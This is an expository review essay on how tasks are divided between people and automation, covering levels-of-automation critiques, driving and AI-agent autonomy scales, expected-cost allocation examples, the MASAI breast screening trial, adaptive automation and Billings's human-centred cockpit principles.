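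David Kaber, who had led the telerobot experiment, accepted much of this criticism in 2018. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he agreed that the experiments conflicted and that the models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He wanted researchers to develop finer-grained models but keep the existing ones in the meantime, since they were "handy" and designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail would not fix a faulty concept, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, was more optimistic and thought researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others. One possible simplification is to keep only the boundary between assessing a situation and choosing an action, which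 fits the existing data better than four separate stages do.

The most practical objection is that labelling a system with a level does not help designers decide what to build. While developing ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and his colleagues had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels. Jamieson also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This anecdote is weak evidence, particularly because it comes from a critic, but the speaker's technical group had been reviewing the idea over five or six meetings.

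The US Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion in 2012, when it advised the defence department to stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. It thought these definitions drew attention to the computer and away from how people and computers work together. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich make the same complaint and want designers to begin with how the person and the machine depend on each other. Sheridan himself has doubts about a science of function allocation. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that designing large systems will remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

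These critics are right that a level is not a design, but designers still have to settle some of the questions that the levels raise. One is whether the controller's silence sends the instruction or blocks it, which the difference between levels 5 and 6 expresses clearly. The scale seems most useful when people apply it to one decision at a time, which is roughly what Sheridan and Verplank devised it for.

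### Driving levels

The best-known descendant of the ten levels is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, which sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot cope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
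| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The SAE levels classify who does which part of the driving, not how well the system drives. A level 4 shuttle that circles one car park ranks above a level 2 car that can steer itself along most motorways, though the car may be the greater technical achievement. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the 2016 edition also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both affect the car's motion. A car that shares control of the steering with the driver through lane-keeping assistance does not gain a level for it.

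Level 3 has the same structure as the breakdown experiments. The driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system signals. EE World reports that Kaber proposed involving people more at this level than SAE's definition requires, particularly in navigating and in monitoring the surroundings and the system. This would presumably keep the driver better prepared, but it would also remove much of the reason for buying a level 3 car, which is that the driver can do something else.

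Even at level 2, the level alone does not predict how drivers behave. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting results from earlier studies. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Some of this conflict is to be expected, because cars at the same level can differ in how they display what they are doing and how strictly they check that the driver is watching.

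### Scales for AI agents

Researchers have begun to define levels for AI agents, though not all on the same basis. In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang defined five levels by the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. They treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can be designed to wait for approval at every step.

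*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) defines levels AL0 to AL4 by an agent's authority to carry out a task, split it into smaller ones, start new tasks, and change who works with whom. An agent at AL2 has only the first of these four kinds of authority, one at AL3 has the first three, and one at AL4 has all four. In this scheme, the level also depends on the task, the context and the way the team works rather than being fixed for a product, so the same agent can be at AL3 when it writes a prototype and AL1 when it works on a medical device.

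The scheme still mixes dimensions. An agent can have or lack each of four kinds of authority, which makes 16 combinations, but the five levels cover only four of these because an agent at AL0 or AL1 has none of the four kinds. An agent that splits up a task but waits for a person to start each part fits no level. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a tool that writes and prioritises software requirements, but do not test whether the levels predict performance.

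A third scale starts from what people are willing to accept. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) adapted five levels from an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) and used them to classify what 448 Microsoft developers wrote about AI in their work. They considered scoring the stages separately but preferred a single level for each task, because it let them compare tasks as different as coding and mentoring.

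To see how the scales differ, suppose a developer gives an agent a bug to fix. The agent plans the steps, edits a copy of the program, runs the tests and submits the change, which takes effect only if the developer approves it.

| Scale | What a higher level means | Likely rating of this agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | The computer makes more of a decision, and later has to tell the person less about it | 5 for releasing the change, 7 or higher for the edits along the way |
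| Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 1–5 | The user takes a smaller part | 4, with the user as approver |
| Hasan and colleagues, 0–4 | The agent has more kinds of authority | 3, because it plans and starts its own steps |
| Choudhuri and colleagues, 1–5 | The developer gives up the work, then the sign-off, then the veto | 3, because the change needs approval |

The agent is rated 3 on both scales, but for different reasons. If the developer stopped requiring approval, the agent would move up on Choudhuri and colleagues' scale but could stay at AL3 on the other, since it still could not reorganise the team. Hasan and colleagues match AL3 to levels 6 and 7 of the original ten, where the computer acts without prior approval, but describe the match as only a reference point. A company's promise to keep its agents "at level 3" therefore means very little unless the company also names the scale.

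### Where developers draw the line

Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models then used a fixed set of rules to sort 1,535 answers about particular tasks into the five levels, and each answer got the level that most of the models chose. Two researchers independently rated a sample, and their ratings agreed closely with the result.

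The median answer was level 3, at which the AI produces the work but it takes effect only after the developer approves it. Level 3 or lower was the limit in 74% of answers. Another 10% accepted level 4, where the AI goes ahead unless the developer vetoes it, and 16% accepted full automation. Most developers therefore chose the side of the Patriot distinction that requires a person's approval.

The level of automation developers would accept depended on the task. If a developer had a 50% chance of accepting more than a given level for coding, the study's odds ratios imply that the chance would be about 63% for testing, review and security. It would be about 30% for design and planning, and 25% for a group of tasks that included communication, learning and mentoring, which one developer in the survey called "a human thing".

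Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Willingness to give up the sign-off was more closely linked to other factors. It was lower for tasks they identified with and higher for mentally demanding ones. These are associations from a single survey, and the effects were modest. The type of task, the developers' feelings about it and their measured traits explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%, which suggests that one fixed level of autonomy for a whole company would suit many of its developers badly.

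The sample also limits the result. The researchers emailed 8,000 people and used answers from 5.6% of them, after dropping 412 whose written answers had no real content. People with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to write something usable. Respondents also described what they wanted, which may not match what they do when a deadline is close.

People may also accept a division of work that doesn't work well. Their greater willingness to give up the sign-off on demanding tasks makes sense because it reduces workload, but mistakes in those tasks may be the hardest to spot, and taking over from the agent may require the most knowledge of what it has done. If the lumberjack effect holds for software, developers are most willing to hand over decisions in the work where they would be least able to recover from a failure.

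## Calculating and changing the allocation

Knowing which tasks developers would hand over does not show how much loss a mistake in those tasks would cause. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, included that loss in deciding whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure. They compared the average loss from the person's errors with the average loss from the machine's.

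### Putting a price on errors

Whoever responds to failures can make two kinds of error. A miss leaves a real failure alone, and a false alarm is a response to a failure that isn't there. If p is the probability of a failure, then:

expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The designer calculates this for the person and for the machine, and gives the function to whichever has the lower cost. Only the error rates differ between the two calculations. The full method also counts the value of correct decisions. The shorter formula can include that value if "cost of a miss" means how much worse it is to miss a failure than to catch it, and "cost of a false alarm" means how much worse it is to respond needlessly than to do nothing.

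In this invented example, somebody must shut down a pump when it is about to fail. One check in 100 comes just before a failure, so p = 0.01. A miss costs 1,000 and a needless shutdown costs 10.

| | Person | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate | 10% | 1% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 10% |
| Average cost of misses per check | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| Average cost of false alarms per check | 0.198 | 0.990 |
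| Expected cost per check | 1.198 | 1.090 |

The machine should respond, even though it shuts down a healthy pump five times as often as the person does. But the margin is small. The two costs are equal when 90p = 0.8(1 − p), or p is about 0.0088, and below that the person should respond. If better maintenance halved the failure rate to one check in 200, the person would cost 0.699 per check and the machine 1.045. The function should then go back to the person, but a designer using the Fitts list would have no reason to reconsider, because neither the person nor the machine would have become better or worse at the job.

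The answer also depends on penalties that a designer may have to guess. If the penalty for a needless shutdown were 12 instead of 10, the person would be the better choice at the original failure rate. Error rates are also hard to estimate because failures are rare. A machine that misses 10% of failures has about a 4% chance of passing 30 staged tests without a miss, so 30 clean tests don't prove that a machine misses only 1%.

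Some designers want to consider more than errors. Knee and Schryver (1989), in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, describe a method by David Meister in which the designer scores each alternative on criteria such as cost, safety, reliability and staffing, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With this method, a good staffing score can offset a bad safety score, which may be unintended. One of the allocation rules they reprint avoids this by first allocating any function whose assignment policy or safety requirements already determine.

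### What the sum leaves out

The person's 10% miss rate presumably comes from people who do the job regularly. If they lose the skill once the machine has taken over, their miss rate will be higher than 10% when the machine breaks down.

The calculation also assumes that either the person or the machine does the task, but they could work together. Suppose the person checks each of the machine's alarms and shuts down the pump only if they also detect a failure. If their errors are independent, the person and machine together catch 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1% of failures and raise false alarms in only 0.2% of healthy checks. The expected cost is 1.110, slightly higher than when the machine works alone.

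If engineers made the machine more sensitive, so that it missed 0.1% of failures but raised false alarms in 30% of healthy checks, it would cost 2.98 per check on its own. With the person checking its alarms, the cost would fall to 1.068, the lowest so far. *Systems with Human Monitors* makes the general point with a mathematical model of an alarm and a person who both watch the same noisy process. Designers usually set the alarm to the threshold at which it performs best by itself, but that is not the best threshold for the pair. The pump example makes the sensitive setting look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of the person's time and assumes that someone who hears an alarm at nearly a third of all checks will keep investigating each one properly.

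There is a limit to how much a pair can gain. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell a failure from normal running by d′, the distance between the two kinds of evidence in standard deviations. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the maximum for the two together as:

d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the machine²)

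A person with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and a machine with a sensitivity of 2.0 could together reach 2.5 at best. If each sets a threshold that makes misses and false alarms equally common, the person errs in about 23% of cases, the machine in 16% and the ideal pair in 11%. The pair can reach this ideal only if their errors are independent and the person gives the machine's evidence exactly the right weight. A person who sees only "alarm" or "no alarm" does not know how strong that evidence was, so the pair will do worse than the ideal.

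### Passing on single cases

When a machine estimates the probability of failure for each case, the allocation can vary from case to case. The machine can keep the cases where its expected loss is lower than a person's and pass the rest to a person. For the pump, this calculation keeps the person's average error rates and adds a loss of 0.5 for the time a person spends on each check.

| Machine's estimate of failure | Cost if it does nothing | Cost if it shuts down the pump | Cost if it asks the person | Cheapest choice |
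| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.71 | Machine does nothing |
| 1% | 10.00 | 9.90 | 1.70 | Ask the person |
| 50% | 500.00 | 5.00 | 50.60 | Machine shuts down the pump |

The machine decides when the chance of failure is below about 0.08% or above about 8.5%, and a person decides the cases in between. In the last row, the machine decides even though the chance of failure is 50%, because a person who misses one failure in ten would let an expensive failure through too often, while a needless shutdown costs little. The machine should refer a case to a person when their judgement is expected to save more than it costs, and the most uncertain cases don't always meet that test.

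Computer scientists call the training of such systems learning to defer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the problem to a 2018 paper by David Madras and colleagues, who included the decisions of human experts in the loss, the penalty that a system learns to minimise. The system trains on past cases and the experts' decisions, learning both how to answer and when to pass a case on. The true loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps when a case switches from machine to person, leaving no slope for the training process to follow. Algorithms therefore minimise a smoother substitute. Much of the theory concerns whether the best rule under the substitute is also the best under the true loss. Some widely used substitutes can fail to find a perfect rule even when the system can represent one.

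The table has a practical weakness because it assumes that the person's error rates are fixed. A person who receives only the middling cases may do worse on them than on the full mix, and will probably get slower and less accurate as the queue grows. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose accuracy changes over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) with experts who have too many cases waiting. Like the controller who no longer keeps ordinary traffic apart, someone who never sees a routine case may also find it harder to recognise an unusual one.

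### Breast screening by risk score

The best-tested allocation of this kind is in a Swedish breast screening programme. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall these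 women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, the software marked suspicious areas on the image, and radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, 2026). The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

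| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

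The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the standard one. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure passed. This shows that it was not much worse on this measure, but the trial does not establish that it was better, because the confidence interval extends from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The figures for aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59, were descriptive. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) therefore overstates the trial's findings.

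The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The AI group therefore had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the two groups almost equally healthy. The extra cancers may be ones that would have been found at a later screening, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring because these are among the least dangerous. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

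The trial also tested two changes at once, because women in the AI group had fewer readings and their radiologists saw risk scores and marks on the images. Sorting women by risk explains most of the saved work, since one reading for nine-tenths of women and two for the rest averages 1.1 readings per woman. The sorting probably does not explain the extra cancers detected, which seem more likely to be due to the scores and marks. A programme that copied only the sorting might therefore save the work without finding more cancers.

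Radiologists in MASAI made 44% fewer readings, but each reading is short. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, gives a time of 30 to 60 seconds per reading. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved amount to about 400 to 800 hours, or 25 to 50 hours for each of the sixteen radiologists over 20 months. The Norwegian study found that halving the number of readings had a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they also do much other work.

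In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination, so the software handled no cases alone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, calculated what would happen if nobody read the 56.7% of examinations that its software tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and the recall rate 15% lower. Because radiologists had in fact read those examinations, the calculation is a good argument for a trial but does not replace one. The radiologists already spent less time on examinations tagged as normal, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those with no tag. That may be complacency or a sensible response to easier images.

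### Does the pair beat its better half?

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so it cannot show how the software would have done alone. This matters for allocation because if the software alone is as accurate as a radiologist using it, the radiologist adds cost without adding accuracy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the standard reference on the question. It combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better where people were stronger than the AI, and worse where the AI was stronger. Combining the two led to losses on decision tasks, but the results were significantly better on tasks that involved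 creating content. The AI in these experiments is now several generations old, so the average is out of date, but the pattern behind it is more durable because it follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a person may overrule it. Overruling a wrong answer gains the pair at most one correct answer, and overruling a right answer loses one. Because there are nine right answers for every wrong one, the person must be at least nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one for the pair to match the AI working alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the person must be at least 49 times as likely. Improving the AI therefore makes it harder for the person to correct it successfully, unless the remaining errors are easy to spot.

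Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it apparently made too little use of its advice. In other studies that Sánchez reviews, people relied on the AI too much, and their accuracy fell sharply when its suggestions were wrong. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would reduce underuse but worsen overreliance.

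GPT-4 is also an old model, and Sánchez found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. The evidence is better for narrow detection tasks, where AI support did improve doctors' results. In a trial of 685 patients, software that highlighted suspicious tissue during colonoscopies raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But this trial too compared doctors with and without AI, and had no group that used AI alone.

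One breast screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, included all the arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist with AI therefore found about 6% more than AI alone, although the confidence intervals overlap. The review averages the results of ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a Korean study, but advises against using the average because the three studies asked different questions. This advice seems right, because "AI support" meant replacing a reader in one study and sorting the cases in another, and those are different allocations.

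Knee and Schryver describe an earlier experiment that suggests one reason why pairs of people and machines disappoint. Technicians diagnosed equipment faults with an expert system, a program that applied rules taken from human specialists. When the technicians only fed the program information and followed its directions, the pairs did worse. The technicians' help mattered most when a fault was outside what the program was designed to handle, but their passive role made it hard for them to notice when this happened.

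### Switching tasks during the work

Adaptive automation lets the machine shift tasks between itself and the person during operation. Prinzel's NASA report *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (2003) describes the ideal as automation that steps in only when a pilot faces more demands than they can handle. The rest of the time, the pilot flies by hand, which should preserve skill and awareness.

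The machine needs a trigger for stepping in. These are the main kinds researchers have considered, with invented examples from a cockpit.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event or phase of the work | The computer takes over fuel management when the descent begins | It acts even if the pilot has time to spare |
| Performance | It takes over when the pilot's steering errors exceed a limit | It acts only after the flying has suffered |
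| Bodily signals | It takes over when heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | The signals differ between people and have other causes |
| Model of the person | It takes over when the tasks due in the next two minutes look like too many | It is only as good as the model |

Any of these can miss an overload or falsely detect one, so a designer can compare them using the formula applied to the pump. The harm from these errors is harder to estimate, because an unwanted switch takes a task from a pilot who was in the middle of it.

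The alternative is to let the person decide when to switch. Prinzel quotes William Rouse's objection that the person who most needs help may be too busy to ask for it. The opposing argument is that a machine that switches by itself gives the person something else to keep track of. In their paper on driving, De Winter and colleagues say that mode errors, such as acting as though the autopilot is on when it is off, are more likely if a system has many modes and can change between them automatically. Prinzel names Billings, David Woods and Earl Wiener among those who warned of dangers in adaptive automation.

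In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) wanted to sharpen the distinction between how much the machine does and who has the authority to change it. A machine might detect the overload and propose to take the fuel task, then either wait for the pilot's consent or act unless the pilot objects within five seconds. Waiting for consent requires a decision from an overloaded pilot, while acting unless the pilot objects requires only a glance, provided that the pilot notices the message.

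Most of the discussion concerns relief for busy people, but in 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested handing work back to people who were monitoring badly. The task was much like the one in the complacency experiments. A computer monitored the engine gauges, and participants had to catch the failures it missed, over three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been catching too few failures did so. Control groups left the gauges to the computer throughout. Every group caught few failures during the first 40 minutes, but after the 10 minutes of manual control, the first two groups caught significantly more.

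This is encouraging, and 10 minutes of manual work in 90 is fairly little. But the benefit may wear off, and the experiment was too short to show how often the manual work would need repeating. It also shows that the two purposes of adaptive automation can conflict. A pilot who monitors badly because other tasks are demanding needs relief according to one measure and more manual work according to another, so the designer must decide which measure should determine the allocation.

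### When both sides adjust

A switching rule can also make the system unstable. Suppose a pilot's workload is 80 on a scale of 100, made up of 20 for managing fuel, 20 for radio calls and 40 for everything else. The computer takes over fuel management when workload exceeds 70 and returns it when workload drops below 70. Taking over the task lowers the pilot's workload to 60, and returning it raises the workload to 80 again, so the task would switch between pilot and computer at every measurement.

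The standard engineering fix is to leave a gap between the two thresholds. If the computer returns the fuel task only when workload is below 50, it will keep the task at 60 and the switching stops.

This fix works if the pilot's behaviour stays the same, but an overloaded pilot also adjusts. If the pilot puts off the radio calls just as the computer takes over the fuel task, workload falls to 40. The computer then hands the fuel task back, which raises workload to 60. The pilot now has room for the radio calls and resumes them, which returns workload to 80. Both responses are reasonable given the workload at the time, but together they restart the cycle. A wider gap would help in this case, but no gap is safe without some idea of what the pilot will do. Waiting for a natural break before returning a task, or telling the pilot about the change in advance, might help more.

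Knee and Schryver wrote in 1989 that a machine sharing work in this way would need a model of its operator, and that each would have to let the other know what it intended. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, try to do the modelling before anyone builds the system. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a detailed computer simulation of a driver's thinking, which advances in steps of 50 milliseconds, and record how it responds to different situations.
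2. Reduce the records to a simple model with a limited number of states.
3. Treat the driving as a game between the automation and this model, and search for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the model does.
4. If there is no such strategy, refine the model or give the automation more actions to choose from, such as emergency braking as well as a warning.

A strategy found in this way is guaranteed only for drivers who behave like the model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose testing each strategy against the detailed simulation and feeding any failures back into the model, but they had not yet done this in their driving example. The example is also simplified and uses a simulated driver. For now, the method is most useful for ruling designs out, because automation that cannot keep a car safe with a simplified driver is unlikely to do better with a real one.

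### Sharing or trading the steering wheel

Drivers have to deal with changing allocations more often than pilots and with much less training. De Winter and colleagues set out two positions that they had debated in front of students for ten years. One favours traded control and the other haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the automation's guidance through the steering wheel.

The main weakness of traded control is the handover. As a rough example with invented but plausible figures, suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres a second) when its automation detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. Hard braking slows the car by 7 metres a second every second, so it needs about 79 metres to stop.

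| Time before the driver brakes | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 133 metres | Stops with 54 metres to spare |
| 3 seconds | 100 metres | Stops with 21 metres to spare |
| 4 seconds | 67 metres | Hits the obstacle at 48 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 33 metres | Hits the obstacle at about 91 km/h |

One extra second can turn a safe stop into a serious crash. Designs should therefore not rely on the average takeover time, because the number of people hurt depends mostly on the slowest drivers. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from level 3 cars, which allow the driver to stop watching the road, and another of 189 studies on the design of takeover warnings. An earlier warning would help, but the car would have to recognise the problem from further away. The car could also start braking before the driver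 responds, so the driver would no longer be the only safeguard.

Shared control avoids the sudden handover because the driver is already steering. Its supporters say that it keeps drivers involved, so they can catch the automation's errors when it reaches its limits. They do not claim that it makes people drive much better. De Winter and Dodou objected in 2011 that shared control gave only meagre improvements over driving by hand. Supporters can reply that driving performance is the wrong measure, but they then have to show that drivers do catch more errors. Shared control also keeps the driver working, and it becomes annoying if the wheel pushes back when the driver steers around a pothole.

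The case for traded control is stronger when the machine takes over from the person. Automatic emergency braking is traded control by de Winter and colleagues' definition, since the car briefly overrides the driver, and it does not depend on the driver being alert. Drivers also need not be out of the loop when the car drives. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which automated driving improved drivers' situation awareness. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because they have more attention to spare for the road.

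Only a few experiments have compared shared and traded control directly, so the debate rests mostly on studies of one or the other. De Winter and colleagues end by agreeing that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. On a quiet motorway, the automation rarely needs help, so the driver gets relief and few handovers. On a busier road with merging traffic and roadworks, the automation would reach its limits more often, and each time a driver with both hands on the wheel would respond a few seconds sooner than one who had been reading.

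## Human-centred automation and the question of final authority

If a lane-keeping system turns the wheel left while the driver turns it right, someone must have decided in advance which of them prevails. Neither shared nor traded control settles this by itself. Human-centred automation settles it by putting the responsible person in command. Billings worked out this principle for airliners in 1991, and it now appears in writing about artificial intelligence.

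### A new kind of accident

Accident rates were level or falling when Billings wrote, but he did not find this reassuring. Forecasters expected airline passenger numbers to grow by 75% by the end of the century. If flights grew in proportion and the accident rate stayed the same, four crashes a year would become seven. Some recent accidents were also of a new kind, in which the automation worked as designed but the crew misunderstood what it was doing.

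In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet on autopilot when its outer right engine lost power. A pilot flying by hand would have used the rudder to stop the aircraft turning towards the dead engine. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it held the left wing down while the aircraft slowed. The captain was busy with the engine. When he finally switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. By then the aircraft had lost parts of its tail, and its wings were bent upwards.

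The investigators blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his reliance on the autopilot. They also noted that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control, much as a controller can hide a clogged pipe by opening a valve. In *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, Rudisill uses the accident to illustrate what critics call "strong and silent" automation.

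Five years later, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 was approaching Bangalore in good weather. It was in a descent mode that keeps the engines at idle, and it would stay there unless both pilots' flight directors were off. The captain under training had switched off his own. The captain checking him pointed out, "But you did not put off mine." The aircraft had slowed to 25 knots below its normal approach speed, and the recovery began 140 feet above the ground. An automatic protection commanded more power, but the engines could not speed up in time. More than 90 of the 146 people on board died.

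Billings did not have the official report on Bangalore, so his account was provisional. Airlines flying the A320 responded by forbidding crews to use the mode below a safe height on final approach. Billings doubted that such a rule was as good as a design that nobody could misunderstand.

The airlines' complaint that there was no philosophy for allocating tasks was already old by then. Elwyn Edwards, in a 1976 paper quoted in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), listed "unclear philosophies" about the partnership between people and machines among the faults of cockpit design.

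### From responsibility to command

Billings presented his philosophy as a set of principles, most of which depend on earlier ones. They can be set out as an argument:

1. The pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight.
2. The pilot must therefore be in command.
3. Nobody can command an operation without being involved in it.
4. Nobody can stay involved without information, including information about the automation.
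5. The pilot must therefore be able to monitor the automation, which requires it to behave predictably.
6. People also make mistakes, so the automation must be able to monitor the pilot.
7. Monitoring works only if each side knows what the other is trying to do.

Most of these steps are claims about how people and machines work, and the accidents support them. The Bangalore crew did not realise in time which mode the aircraft was in, so they could not predict what it would do. At least two other incidents support the sixth step. In each, pilots of a twin-engined airliner shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after take-off, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controls. A confirmation prompt from the computer could have alerted them to the mistake and still left the decision to them.

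The fourth step is harder to satisfy than it looks, because putting information on a display does not ensure that a busy pilot takes it in. Several clearly visible instruments in the China Airlines cockpit showed that the autopilot was close to its limits, but the crew did not notice them.

The second step is the most open to dispute. Billings treats it as an axiom of civil aviation, and its appeal comes from the reasonable idea that nobody should have to answer for something they cannot control. Designers can respect that idea by giving the pilot control, but lawmakers can also respect it by making somebody else responsible. Billings objected to electronic engine controls that cut an engine back to idle when it spun too fast, without checking whether the other engines were running. An airline could insist on an override for the pilot, as he would prefer, or accept the device and hold the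 manufacturer responsible for the loss of power. The argument from responsibility gives no reason to prefer either option, because the present assignment of responsibility is one of its premises.

A person can also be responsible for a whole operation without controlling every part of it. A driver is responsible for the car but cannot make its anti-lock brakes lock the wheels, and few people think this is unfair.

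Billings's second argument for command does not depend on the law. Aircraft sometimes fail in ways that no designer foresaw, and people can improvise. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew still got the aircraft to Sioux City, where it crashed on landing, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived. From later simulations, investigators concluded that no crew could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully.

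This is a better argument, and a strong reason to keep a person with wide authority on board for emergencies that nobody has planned for. It applies much less to a foreseeable danger, such as flying too slowly, because engineers can choose a response in advance and test it thousands of times.

### Who should lower the wheels?

Billings also listed ten attributes that automation should have, arranged in pairs.

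| Attribute | Its partner |
| --- | --- |
| Accountable: it can explain what it did | Subordinate: the pilot can overrule it |
| Predictable: pilots can foresee what it will do | Adaptable: it changes its behaviour to suit the circumstances |
| Comprehensible: pilots can understand it | Flexible: pilots can use it in different ways |
| Dependable: pilots can trust it to do what they ordered | Informative: it keeps pilots informed |
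| Error-resistant: it makes mistakes hard to commit | Error-tolerant: it catches mistakes or limits the harm |

In the first four pairs, more of one attribute can mean less of the other. Automation that adapts to many situations, for example, is harder to predict. The last two attributes work together.

Billings also arranged the pilot's possible roles along a continuum. At one end, the pilot moves the controls directly. Next come assisted and shared control, followed by delegation, in which the pilot gives the autopilot a heading or a height to hold. Then the pilot manages by consent, approving each new phase of the flight, or by exception, stepping in only to object. At the far end, the automation operates by itself. The A320 offered an example of management by consent, since it would not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot acted. Billings leaned towards consent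 because it keeps the pilot involved, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to stop it from becoming a formality.

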